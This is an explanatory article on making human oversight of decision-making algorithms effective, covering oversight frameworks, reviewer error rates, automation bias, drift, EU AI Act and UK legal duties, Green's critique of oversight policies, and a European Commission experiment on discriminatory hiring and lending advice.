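# Making human oversight of algorithms work in practice: finding problems and putting them right

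## What it takes to oversee an algorithm

Organisations use algorithms to make or influence decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview, which patient a doctor sees first, or whether a family receives a benefit. Some learn statistical patterns from past cases, while others follow rules programmers wrote. Both kinds make mistakes, and a single fault can affect thousands of decisions before anyone notices. Human oversight means giving people the job of noticing such mistakes and acting on them. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act require it for systems that pose a high risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

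The organisation that builds a system is its provider, and the organisation that uses it is its deployer. A hospital that buys diagnostic software is a deployer, and may know little about how the software works internally. An overseer is a person assigned to watch an algorithm's work and step in when it goes wrong. An override is an overseer's decision to go against the algorithm's recommendation.

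Having overseers does not guarantee that oversight works. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a British example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was used.

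### Monitoring and intervention

Researchers have studied human control of machines for decades, mostly in cockpits, power stations and factories. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) drew on that work to build a general framework for AI systems. The framework grew out of a week of discussion among computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in summer 2025. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises that discussion.

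The framework defines oversight as a "deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks", and divides it into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring means checking a system's behaviour and outputs against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a legal standard. Intervention means acting on a risk that monitoring has found, by correcting an output, halting the process, passing the case to someone senior or having the system retrained. Because oversight must be deliberate, a clerk who spots a wrong letter is an overseer only if someone gave her that task and trained her for it.

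In practice, monitoring and intervention form a loop, because each intervention changes what there is to monitor next. For example, a radiologist monitoring software that marks suspected bleeding on head scans notices that it has missed a bleed. She judges how dangerous the miss is, decides to override the software, and changes the report. If she also tells the hospital's safety officer, and the officer finds the same kind of miss in other patients, the clinical lead may suspend the software for that type of patient and notify the provider.

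Monitoring and intervention can fail independently. Gaube and colleagues argue that monitoring works only if the right information exists and reaches the overseer in time, and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention requires an overseer with the authority and skill to act, and an action that is feasible at that moment. For example, a radiologist who is fully informed but cannot edit the report is in the same position as Ofqual's advisers.

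Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less frequent and less severe, and they describe three increasingly ambitious ways to achieve this. In handover, a person takes control once the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, a person finds bad outputs among good ones. In synergy, the person and system together outperform either alone, which requires the person to leave good outputs untouched as well as fix bad ones. Judging oversight by its results is demanding because an organisation has to know what would have happened without its overseers, and few organisations can show that by pointing to a procedure.

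### Case review, system monitoring and outside supervision

One person watching one stream of outputs is rarely enough, so the framework has at least three layers: real-time, systemic and compliance. These correspond closely to the familiar practices of case review, system monitoring and outside supervision. In case review, a person checks a single output and can change it. System monitoring tracks results over many cases to find faults that no single case shows. In outside supervision, a regulator, auditor, court or ombudsman checks the organisation itself.

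Gaube and colleagues use an invented hiring system to show how the layers fit together. Applicants record video answers to interview questions. One program transcribes the answers, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, scores each person's fit for the job from 0 to 100%. Transcription is the weak point. Poor audio causes errors, which are worse for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower an applicant's score.

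| Form of oversight | Layer in the framework | What the overseer watches | What the overseer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case review | Real-time | A hiring manager checks one interview for poor audio and transcription errors | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
| System monitoring | Systemic | A technician follows accuracy and fairness measures, including shifts in scores between groups | Warn the other overseers or stop the scoring software |
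| Outside supervision | Compliance | A compliance officer judges whether problems that colleagues report amount to unfair treatment | Stop the scoring software and propose repairs |

The hiring manager can step in when a bad microphone hurts one applicant's score, but has no way to see that non-native speakers score lower as a group. The technician can see that pattern but isn't trained to judge whether a particular applicant would do the job well, so each needs to hear from the other. Writing down the roles also showed that, with two people formally responsible, each may leave the problem to the other.

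The layers and practices correspond only loosely in two places. The framework's first layer acts before harm occurs, but case review can happen long after a decision, for example when somebody appeals. Also, the compliance officer in the example works for the employer and may hesitate to stop a system that management chose, which is one reason for having regulators and courts as well. Some practitioners share this doubt about internal oversight. At workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, one participant asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures are so common (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*).

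### Power, knowledge and the will to act

The framework takes its account of the individual overseer from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, in which Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) asked when a person can reliably reduce a risk. Their answer begins with three requirements that most people would recognise from any responsible job.

The overseer needs power to change the situation, and what that takes depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report faults to the provider. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the overseer influence. Examples are pressing a broken stop button and objecting in a workplace where everyone ignores the overseer's objections by default.

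The overseer also needs to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what effect each would have. This knowledge can be incomplete as long as it is good enough for the task. The overseer needs enough time as well, because a person with a few seconds to respond to a warning may never work out what it is about.

The last of the three requirements is fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer has to want to reduce the risk. The job can discourage this. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must prevent unfair selection but also invite only the candidates who look most promising. These duties conflict if the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people with lower scores. An overseer who must file a report after each override may also let doubtful outputs through to avoid the paperwork.

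Their original list has a fourth condition, self-control, which people lack when they are exhausted or when their job is too dull for anyone to stay focused. Two of them shortened the list to three in a summary for the Dagstuhl seminar, with "control and power" as a single item.

On most philosophical accounts, power, knowledge and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. Sterz and colleagues therefore say that an overseer is effective exactly when they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions. It follows that if an organisation gives someone the title of overseer without the power or the knowledge, that person is not morally responsible for what goes wrong. Gaube and colleagues make a similar point about overseers who are blamed for failures that designers or managers caused.

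The conditions are deliberately vague, because what counts as "sufficient" knowledge differs between an operating theatre and an admissions office. They are useful for finding out why an arrangement cannot work, but a different tool is needed to estimate how many errors an overseer who meets all of them will still miss.

### Monitoring as signal detection

An overseer either flags an output or lets it pass, and the output is either wrong or correct, so there are four possible results. Flagging a wrong output is a hit, and letting it pass is a miss. Flagging a correct output is a false alarm. Most of the time, the overseer lets a correct output pass, and nobody remarks on it.

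Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing oversight with signal detection theory, a branch of statistics and psychology that deals with exactly these four results. Suppose that every case leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average than correct ones, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, and psychologists write it as d′. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer flags a case. If both ranges follow a bell curve of the same width, then

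d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve.

It is easy to mistake an improved ability to tell two kinds of case apart for a stricter criterion. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research on attention, Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount an example from a 1961 symposium. A participant described observers who, with practice, made more correct detections (hits) and fewer false alarms, and he supposed that their criterion had become stricter. The psychologist Donald Broadbent corrected him, explaining that a stricter criterion lowers both hits and false alarms. If hits rise while false alarms fall, the observers have become better at telling the two kinds of case apart.

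A hit rate alone is a poor measure of how well a reviewer detects errors, because a reviewer who flags everything catches every error. Telling reviewers to "be more careful" may only change their criterion (how readily they flag a case), whereas better information or training can raise their sensitivity (how well they distinguish errors from correct outputs).

All of this assumes that someone can tell which outputs are wrong. A patient's later course may show whether a scan was misread. But Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can identify unfair outputs. A hiring score might be fair if the standard is equal accuracy for all groups but unfair if it is equal invitation rates, so reviewers who apply different standards will flag different cases.

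### A million decisions a year

A hypothetical example shows how much the four results matter. A system makes 1,000,000 decisions a year and gets 2% of them, or 20,000, wrong. One reviewer can handle 15,000 cases a year, at about six minutes each. Reviewing every decision would take 67 reviewers, while reviewing a random sample of 5%, or 50,000 cases, would take between three and four.

The sample contains about 1,000 wrong decisions and 49,000 correct ones. If the reviewers catch 60% of the errors and wrongly flag 5% of the correct decisions, they will find 600 errors, miss 400 and raise 2,450 false alarms. About four in five of their flags will be mistaken, because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1.

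If the decisions are yes-or-no and every flag reverses one, the reviewers correct 600 decisions and spoil 2,450, so the number of wrong decisions in the sample rises from 1,000 to 2,850. To do more good than harm at a 60% hit rate, the reviewers would have to keep their false alarm rate below about 1.2%. A second, more careful look at the 3,050 flagged cases avoids most of this damage and takes only about a fifth of one reviewer's year.

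Telling the reviewers to flag more or less readily does not solve the problem. Their sensitivity, by the formula above, is about 1.9. If it stays there and only the criterion moves, the results for the same sample are roughly these:

| Criterion | Errors caught | Correct decisions flagged | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 33% | 1% | 330 | 670 | 490 |
| Middling | 60% | 5% | 600 | 400 | 2,450 |
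| Lenient | 81% | 15% | 810 | 190 | 7,350 |

If nobody checks their flags, even the strict reviewers make more decisions wrong than they correct. Which row is best depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm, and that differs between a missed bleed in the brain and a delayed job interview.

In this example, checking a sample of 50,000 cases can work very well for monitoring the system, because the sample is more than large enough to estimate how often the system as a whole goes wrong. It does very little as case review, since it catches only 600 of the year's 20,000 errors (3%) and leaves the other 950,000 decisions unchecked. Reviewing every case would catch 12,000 errors and miss 8,000, but it would also mean paying 67 salaries and dealing with 49,000 false alarms.

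An organisation cannot know that its reviewers catch 60% of wrong outputs unless it measures how many they catch. One way is to run a seeded-error test, in which the organisation mixes outputs it knows are wrong into the reviewers' work and counts how many they catch.

### Why reviewers miss errors

The example assumes a fixed hit rate of 60%, but real hit rates change, and they often fall. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among the experienced ones. The bias is hard to train away because it begins as a reasonable response to a reliable system. As Sterz and colleagues note, a person who works with such a system has good reason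 to pay attention to other things. If nothing bad happens for a while, this becomes a habit that psychologists call "learned carelessness". One possible remedy is to let reviewers form their own opinion before they see the system's output.

A second difficulty is vigilance, the ability to stay alert for something that seldom happens. In laboratory studies that began in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching for rare signals detected fewer of them after the first half hour. Breaks and feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay special attention had no effect. Researchers still disagree about the cause. In some experiments observers become less able to distinguish signals, in others they only become more reluctant to report them, and in some they may have stopped looking.

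The rarity of errors also affects how often people report them. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment from the 1960s in which observers saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report the rows where one disk was slightly larger. The share of such rows varied between 2% and 36%. The more common they were, the more often observers reported one, both correctly and incorrectly. Deciding whether a benefit claim is sound is slower and more complex than comparing disks, so the experiment's figures don't apply directly. The direction of the effect is still worrying, because an algorithm good enough to put into service usually has an error rate near the low end of that range.

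In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) anticipated much of this in industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, the person cannot verify its decisions one by one and can only judge whether they look acceptable. She called this kind of monitoring an impossible task. The operator's skills also fade from lack of use, so when a fault occurs, a formerly experienced operator may respond like a beginner. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training.

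Bainbridge was sceptical of easy fixes. Operators are often made to keep a log so that they pay attention, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." Alarms help, but someone has to notice when an alarm breaks. She also warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The same concern applies to seeded-error tests, although their wrong outputs need never reach a real person. Bainbridge wrote about people who take over a physical process within seconds or minutes. A caseworker with a file has more time, but has the same odd task of checking a machine that was bought for its superior judgement.

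### Small groups and slow changes

System monitoring avoids some of these limits because it relies on counts rather than on anyone's alertness. However, the counts are only informative when they cover enough cases.

If a group of people receives 1% of the million decisions, the sample of 50,000 will contain about 500 of their cases. About 10 of those will be wrong if the system errs at its usual rate of 2%, and about 20 if the group's error rate has doubled. If the monitoring team investigates whenever it counts 16 or more errors, it will investigate about one time in twenty when the error rate hasn't changed, and about 85% of the time when it has doubled.

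A smaller sample of 5,000 would still be ample for the system as a whole, since a doubled error rate would raise the count from 100 errors to 200. But it would include only 50 cases from the small group, with one expected error at the usual rate and two at the doubled rate. The group would show two or more errors about a quarter of the time at the usual rate, and one or none about 40% of the time at the doubled rate. No rule for interpreting such small counts can reliably tell the two rates apart, so an organisation could report excellent overall figures for years while one minority has twice the usual error rate.

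Even the 500 cases are enough only if somebody counts the errors accurately. The reviewers in the example would raise about 30 flags in that group at the usual error rate and 36 at the doubled rate. Most of these flags would be false alarms, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If a second check removed the false alarms, the count would be about 6 at the usual rate and 12 at the doubled rate, and a comparable rule for investigating would catch the doubling about two times in three. It would be better to reserve 500 of the small sample's 5,000 places for the group than to draw the whole sample purely at random, but that requires a record of who belongs to the group, which a deployer may not keep.

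Drift, the other fault that case review tends to overlook, is a change in a model's performance that happens because the data or the setting has changed since the model was built. The interview software might drift if applicants began recording on a new platform with poorer sound. Suppose the error rate in the million decisions rises from 2% to 3%, an extra 10,000 wrong decisions a year. A reviewer who handles 60 cases a day would meet, on average, 1.8 errors a day instead of 1.2, and would have to be very observant to notice. In the 50,000-case sample, the number of errors would rise from 1,000 to 1,500, which chance could not explain.

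That again assumes that someone knows the right answers. Rao and colleagues list this among the main obstacles to monitoring in practice, because correct answers often arrive late, are expensive to obtain or never come, and some organisations have no baseline to compare against. Their participants also complained that it was unclear what anyone should do once monitoring had found an anomaly.

### Correction and redress

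Once a fault is found, remediation should follow, in the form of both correction and redress. Correction means changing or stopping a system so that the fault does not recur. Redress means undoing or compensating the harm to people it has already affected. The interventions that Gaube and colleagues list are mostly forms of correction. Overseers override an output before it takes effect, or retrain and redesign the system to prevent future harm. An organisation can do all of that promptly without helping anyone it has already wronged. In the hiring example, stopping the scoring software protects next month's applicants, but the people it rejected because of a garbled transcript get no redress unless someone finds them and reviews their applications again.

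Finding the people affected by an error is a separate job from detecting it. Suppose the sample of 50,000 has revealed that the small group's error rate doubled to 4%. Over the year that makes about 400 wrong decisions among the group's 10,000, and the sample contained only 20 of them. Reviewing the other 9,500 cases would take one reviewer about eight months, which most organisations could afford. At a 60% hit rate, the reviewer would miss about 150 of the remaining 380 people, so the deployer would also need a way for people to come forward themselves. A participant quoted by Rao and colleagues asked whether, if harm arises, there is "some way to backtrack". There is one only if the deployer kept the inputs, the outputs and the version of the system behind each decision.

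## Laws that require human oversight

Lawmakers have made some of the practices described so far compulsory. New York City, for example, requires audits of hiring algorithms, and the EU's Digital Services Act lets users of online platforms appeal against moderation decisions. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates the overseer's job most directly.

The Act's oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and deciding who receives welfare benefits. The second is AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices. Cars are largely exempt because separate vehicle laws cover them.

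### What providers and deployers must do

Article 14 is about the provider. It requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use, in order to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build safeguards into the product or specify ones for the deployer to put in place. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

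- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

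Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when an Annex III system helps make decisions about them. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must inform the provider and the regulator without undue delay and stop using the system.

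Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, credits Article 14 with addressing what oversight consists of, not only whether a person is present. Crick is chief scientific adviser at a British government department but wrote in a personal capacity. The two articles cover most of the power and knowledge that Sterz and colleagues say an overseer needs. They leave out the overseer's motives, so someone with conflicting duties, like the personnel manager described earlier, could lawfully hold the job. Neither article requires anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch.

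The minimum period for keeping logs may also be too short for redress. In the earlier example of a million decisions a year, a deployer that found the fault in December and kept only six months of logs would have lost the records for everyone affected before June.

### After someone finds a fault

Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system throughout its life by collecting and analysing data on its performance, including data from deployers, and checking that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Monitoring by the provider matters because one hospital may see too few cases to notice a fault that is obvious across fifty.

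Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. As the law firm Latham & Watkins explains, the provider must report such an incident to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on sale. The deadline is usually 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, but it is ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider must then investigate and correct the fault, but it must inform the regulator before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

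An unfair hiring score can count as a serious incident if it breaks discrimination law. But the time limit for reporting it starts only when somebody becomes aware of the problem, which may take years if nobody counts errors by group.

According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, these regulators can inspect a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, demand corrections and impose penalties. Under Article 79, if an authority finds that a risky system breaks the Act's rules, it can order the responsible company to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the company does nothing, the authority can restrict or ban the system.

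The measures above all concern correction. Anyone who suspects a breach may complain to the authority, which must take the complaint into account, and Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of some decisions based on an Annex III system. Neither provision requires a deployer to find the other people it wronged, reopen their cases or compensate them, so redress depends mostly on discrimination, data protection and liability law.

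### Duties in force and duties postponed

Most of the oversight duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Articles 14 and 26. For Annex III uses they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and for products from 2 August 2028. The lawmakers' main reasons were that the technical standards and guidance that companies would follow were late, and so were many of the national authorities.

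| Duty | Who has it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design for oversight (Article 14) | Provider | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Competent overseers, monitoring, suspension, logs (Article 26) | Deployer | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Provider | Formally in force since August 2026, probably with little effect yet |
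| Serious-incident reports (Article 73) | Provider | Formally in force since August 2026, probably with little effect yet |
| Orders to correct or withdraw (Article 79) | National authorities | In force, but only useful against breaches of rules that already apply |

The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73, but these articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems is in the postponed part. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans. Lawyers at Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, give December 2027 and August 2028 as the starting dates for the obligations of high-risk providers and deployers, and those dates will probably apply in practice.

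The rules that authorities can already enforce do not require an employer or a hospital to appoint an overseer. They include bans on manipulative AI and some kinds of social scoring, along with duties to label AI-generated images and to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

Many existing systems will be exempt from the oversight rules even after the new dates. The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If a company sold one unit of a model before the deadline, later units of the same model are exempt too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but there is no such end date for private employers. Drift can make a model less accurate without any change to its design, so drift alone would not bring an exempt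 system under the rules.

Two other changes in the Omnibus already affect overseers. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it, but now they must only "take measures to support" that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. The second change helps system monitoring by allowing providers and deployers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. A deployer that had no lawful way to count errors by group may therefore have one now, although the new provision does not require it to count them.

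### Which countries have named their authorities

Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify products. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, counted nine of the 27 states as having named both by 17 June 2026. Another 12 had named one, drafted a law or announced a plan, and six had named none. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight countries on the Commission's list of national contact points in March, and the Commission marked three of those as awaiting final adoption.

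The sources disagree about Denmark. The Institute includes it among the nine because a Danish law named the authorities in 2025. But in August 2026 the Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) that the country had yet to appoint a national supervisor.

These lists name the authorities, but there is no comparable count of their staff. The Act requires each authority to have adequate money, equipment and people, but designation may mean little more than an extra task for an existing office. Ireland, for instance, divided the work among 15 existing bodies, while Cyprus gave all of it to its communications commissioner. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the Commission over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

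The Commission's AI Office does some of the work. It generally supervises companies that build systems on their own general-purpose AI models, while national authorities supervise the separate organisations that use those systems. A national authority that suspects one of these companies of a breach can ask the Office to step in, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Staff numbers are also small at this level, with 36 people in the EU's unit for evaluating AI models in July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

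The lack of a market surveillance authority also weakens other supervisors. All 27 states have named the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions and ombudsmen. Under the Omnibus, these bodies must request documents about AI systems through the market surveillance authority. In the six countries that had no such authority in June, they could not request documents unless another law let them approach the company directly.

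### British law and the decisions it leaves out

Article 22C of the UK GDPR, the United Kingdom's main data protection law, gives rights to people affected by significant decisions that a machine makes alone using their personal data. Since 5 February 2026, they have had the right to learn about such a decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these safeguards do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved, even when an AI recommendation strongly influenced the result. Someone whose application is rejected by a computer alone can insist that a person look at it, but they have no such right under Article 22C if an official reads the file and accepts the same computer's mistaken recommendation. Automation bias makes officials likely to accept such mistakes, so the law withdraws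 its specific safeguards in cases where the reviewer may have added little protection.

Huq thinks an older rule could fill part of the gap. In a 1970s case about schools in Tameside, a minister overruled the local council because he doubted that it could select grammar school pupils in time without its teachers' cooperation. He never established whether it could. Lord Diplock said that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Huq argues that officials who rely heavily on an AI recommendation should therefore check whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as checking the facts of the case.

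This is a modest protection. Courts largely let the authority decide how far to inquire, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. The legal scholar Paul Craig has suggested stricter review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq replies that the existing test can adapt, because when officials depend on a system, its reliability becomes central to making a rational decision. Under either approach, the affected person has to go to court, and the duty does not bind private employers or lenders.

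Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, concluded in a report on 14 September 2026 that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough", as Crick recounts. The committee thought reviewers should be informed and independent enough to form an opinion that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that they also need permission and time to act on that opinion. The committee called for a new AI law with prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent statutory oversight body. The government is not obliged to adopt these recommendations.

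### Green's objections

A more fundamental criticism is that such laws require something people cannot do. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including an early draft of the AI Act. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten were about two controversial kinds of risk-scoring tool in American criminal justice and child protection.

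Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Green considers this the weakest approach, because an organisation can avoid the restriction by having someone rubber-stamp the results. British law closes part of this loophole by requiring human involvement to be meaningful. Green also objects that a right to human review after the event puts the burden on people who have already suffered harm, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use that right.

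Another 14 documents rely on officials to use their discretion to depart from the algorithm. Green cites evidence that people use this discretion badly. London police officers who checked matches from live facial recognition judged three times as many correct as really were. American judges, by contrast, often kept defendants in jail when an algorithm recommended release. Several studies also found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

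The remaining seven documents call for "meaningful" oversight, which broadly means that reviewers can disagree with the system, understand it and weigh other evidence. Green found little evidence that the remedies they propose work. In experiments, explanations of an algorithm's output sometimes made people trust it more even when it was wrong, and showing people how a model worked made them worse at detecting its errors. Automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check.

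This evidence shows that the law cannot assume human oversight works, but it does not show that oversight always fails. Much of it comes from experiments, often with members of the public instead of professionals. Overrides in court are also hard to classify as right or wrong, because a judge may properly consider factors that the algorithm leaves out. The unequal treatment of defendants with the same score is harder to excuse. Green also acknowledges a contrary case, in which child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many erroneous scores.

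Green also objects that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as the judges kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence under appeal because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular. If the score may not change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it may, the court should have asked whether the tool was good enough.

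Oversight rules can also shift blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more carefully, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to use the system.

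### Evidence and approval before adoption

Green would keep human overseers but stop treating them as the main safeguard. Green would also require government agencies to publish a written justification for an algorithm and obtain approval before using it in important decisions.

The agency would first show that the use is acceptable in principle, since Green thinks some uses, such as facial recognition by police, should be illegal however accurate they become. It would then consider how much individual judgement the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little judgement and the algorithm has passed rigorous and open tests, the algorithm can decide with little human involvement, and too much might make the results worse. In mixed cases people should decide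 by default, and the agency could add an algorithm only if research showed that it improved their decisions.

Where people would work with an algorithm, the agency would have to test how well they perform together. Green suggests laboratory experiments with members of the public, which are quick and cheap, followed by experiments with the professionals who would use the system. The agency would have to provide evidence that the overseers could do their job before counting on them as a safeguard.

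Approval would come from the public or an elected body. Green's model for local government is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to report publicly on surveillance technology and get the city council's permission before using it. For state and federal agencies, he suggests using the existing American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and responds to them.

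The AI Act includes a weak version of this. From December 2027, Article 27 will require public bodies and some private ones to assess, before they first use an Annex III system, how it could affect fundamental rights. They will have to describe their oversight measures and notify the authority of the results, but they will not have to prove that the measures work or put the plan to a vote.

### Better design and later faults

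One reply to Green is that poor design causes the failures he describes. Green partly agrees, and calls the limits of better oversight an "open empirical question". He mentions evidence that people do better when they make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. The organisation of the work also matters. In the earlier example of a million decisions, a second look at flagged cases avoided most of the damage from false alarms.

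Green still doubts that design can fully solve the problem. Like Bainbridge, he thinks it is impossible for people to check a machine bought for its superior judgement. He adds that the law is meant to provide both the consistency of rules and the flexibility of human judgement but doesn't specify which should prevail, so nobody knows what successful oversight would look like. He also argues that even perfect oversight would not justify using an algorithm for an unjust purpose. This last argument is strong against surveillance but weak against software that looks for bleeding on a head scan, where the aim is uncontroversial and errors are the main concern.

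The reply about design is therefore a weaker objection to Green's proposal than it first seems, because an agency whose design works can show that in a trial and win approval. It is a better argument against banning human oversight, which Green does not want. It also points to a weakness in Article 14, which requires a design that makes effective oversight possible but doesn't require a trial to show that it happens. The delayed technical standards could add that requirement. A European Commission experiment with hiring and lending staff shows what such a trial can look like.

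The objection that prior approval cannot catch faults that appear later is harder to answer. A model can drift after a successful trial, and its overseers can grow careless over months, which a short laboratory study would not reveal. A trial may also be too small to expose faults that affect only a minority.

Green anticipates some of this. He notes that judges' use of algorithms has shifted over time, and he would require each agency to plan how it will monitor its overseers after adoption, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. But his proposal sets no deadline for reporting a fault, gives no regulator the power to withdraw a system, and offers no redress to people the system has harmed. The AI Act provides the first two, at least on paper, so combining its later duties with Green's earlier ones would work better than either alone.

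A council's vote to approve a flawed system could make it look safe and give its managers an excuse when it fails. Green identifies the same risk in human oversight. If approval expired after a fixed period, the risk would be lower because the agency would have to return with error rates and override records from real use.

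## Hiring and lending staff checking AI advice: a European Commission experiment

In summer 2023 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested whether professionals would stop an AI system from discriminating. It recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or retail banking in Italy and Germany, and asked them to choose between applicants for jobs or loans. About a third got advice from a system that favoured men and Germans, a third from one that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest chose alone. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) gives a full account. The experiment resembles the trials that Green wants agencies to run before they adopt an algorithm, although no employer or bank planned to use these systems.

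### Applicants, advice and rewards

The applicants were 528 members of the public in the two countries who had completed two tasks online a few months earlier. In one, they spent five minutes adding sets of four single-digit numbers, and got 61 sums right on average. In the other, they decided how much they would repay of a loan of 100 points that grew to 300. They could repay any amount, including nothing, and repaid 108 points on average.

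These results determined what the professionals earned. A personnel specialist paid a wage of 100 points to the person they hired and received 4 points for each correct sum, while a banker received whatever the borrower had decided to repay. A hundred points were worth €4.30.

The researchers trained the advisory systems on the same results. The "generic" version predicted performance from age, education, income, a score for motivation and self-confidence (labelled "interview"), gender and nationality. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality. The team had first tried to keep them and correct the bias statistically, but could not protect both at once, so it removed both. Accuracy fell from just over 91% to 84.5%. The "fair" version could still discriminate indirectly, since income, for example, may differ between men and women.

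Before seeing any applicants, each professional stated which characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. They then chose between the two applicants in each of 12 pairs. Those who received AI advice saw a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade, on a five-step scale from two minus signs to two plus signs. These grades made the discrimination visible. In a sample screen from the team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the man has two plus signs next to his gender and the woman has two minus signs. The researchers also told users of the generic system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and that they were free to ignore it.

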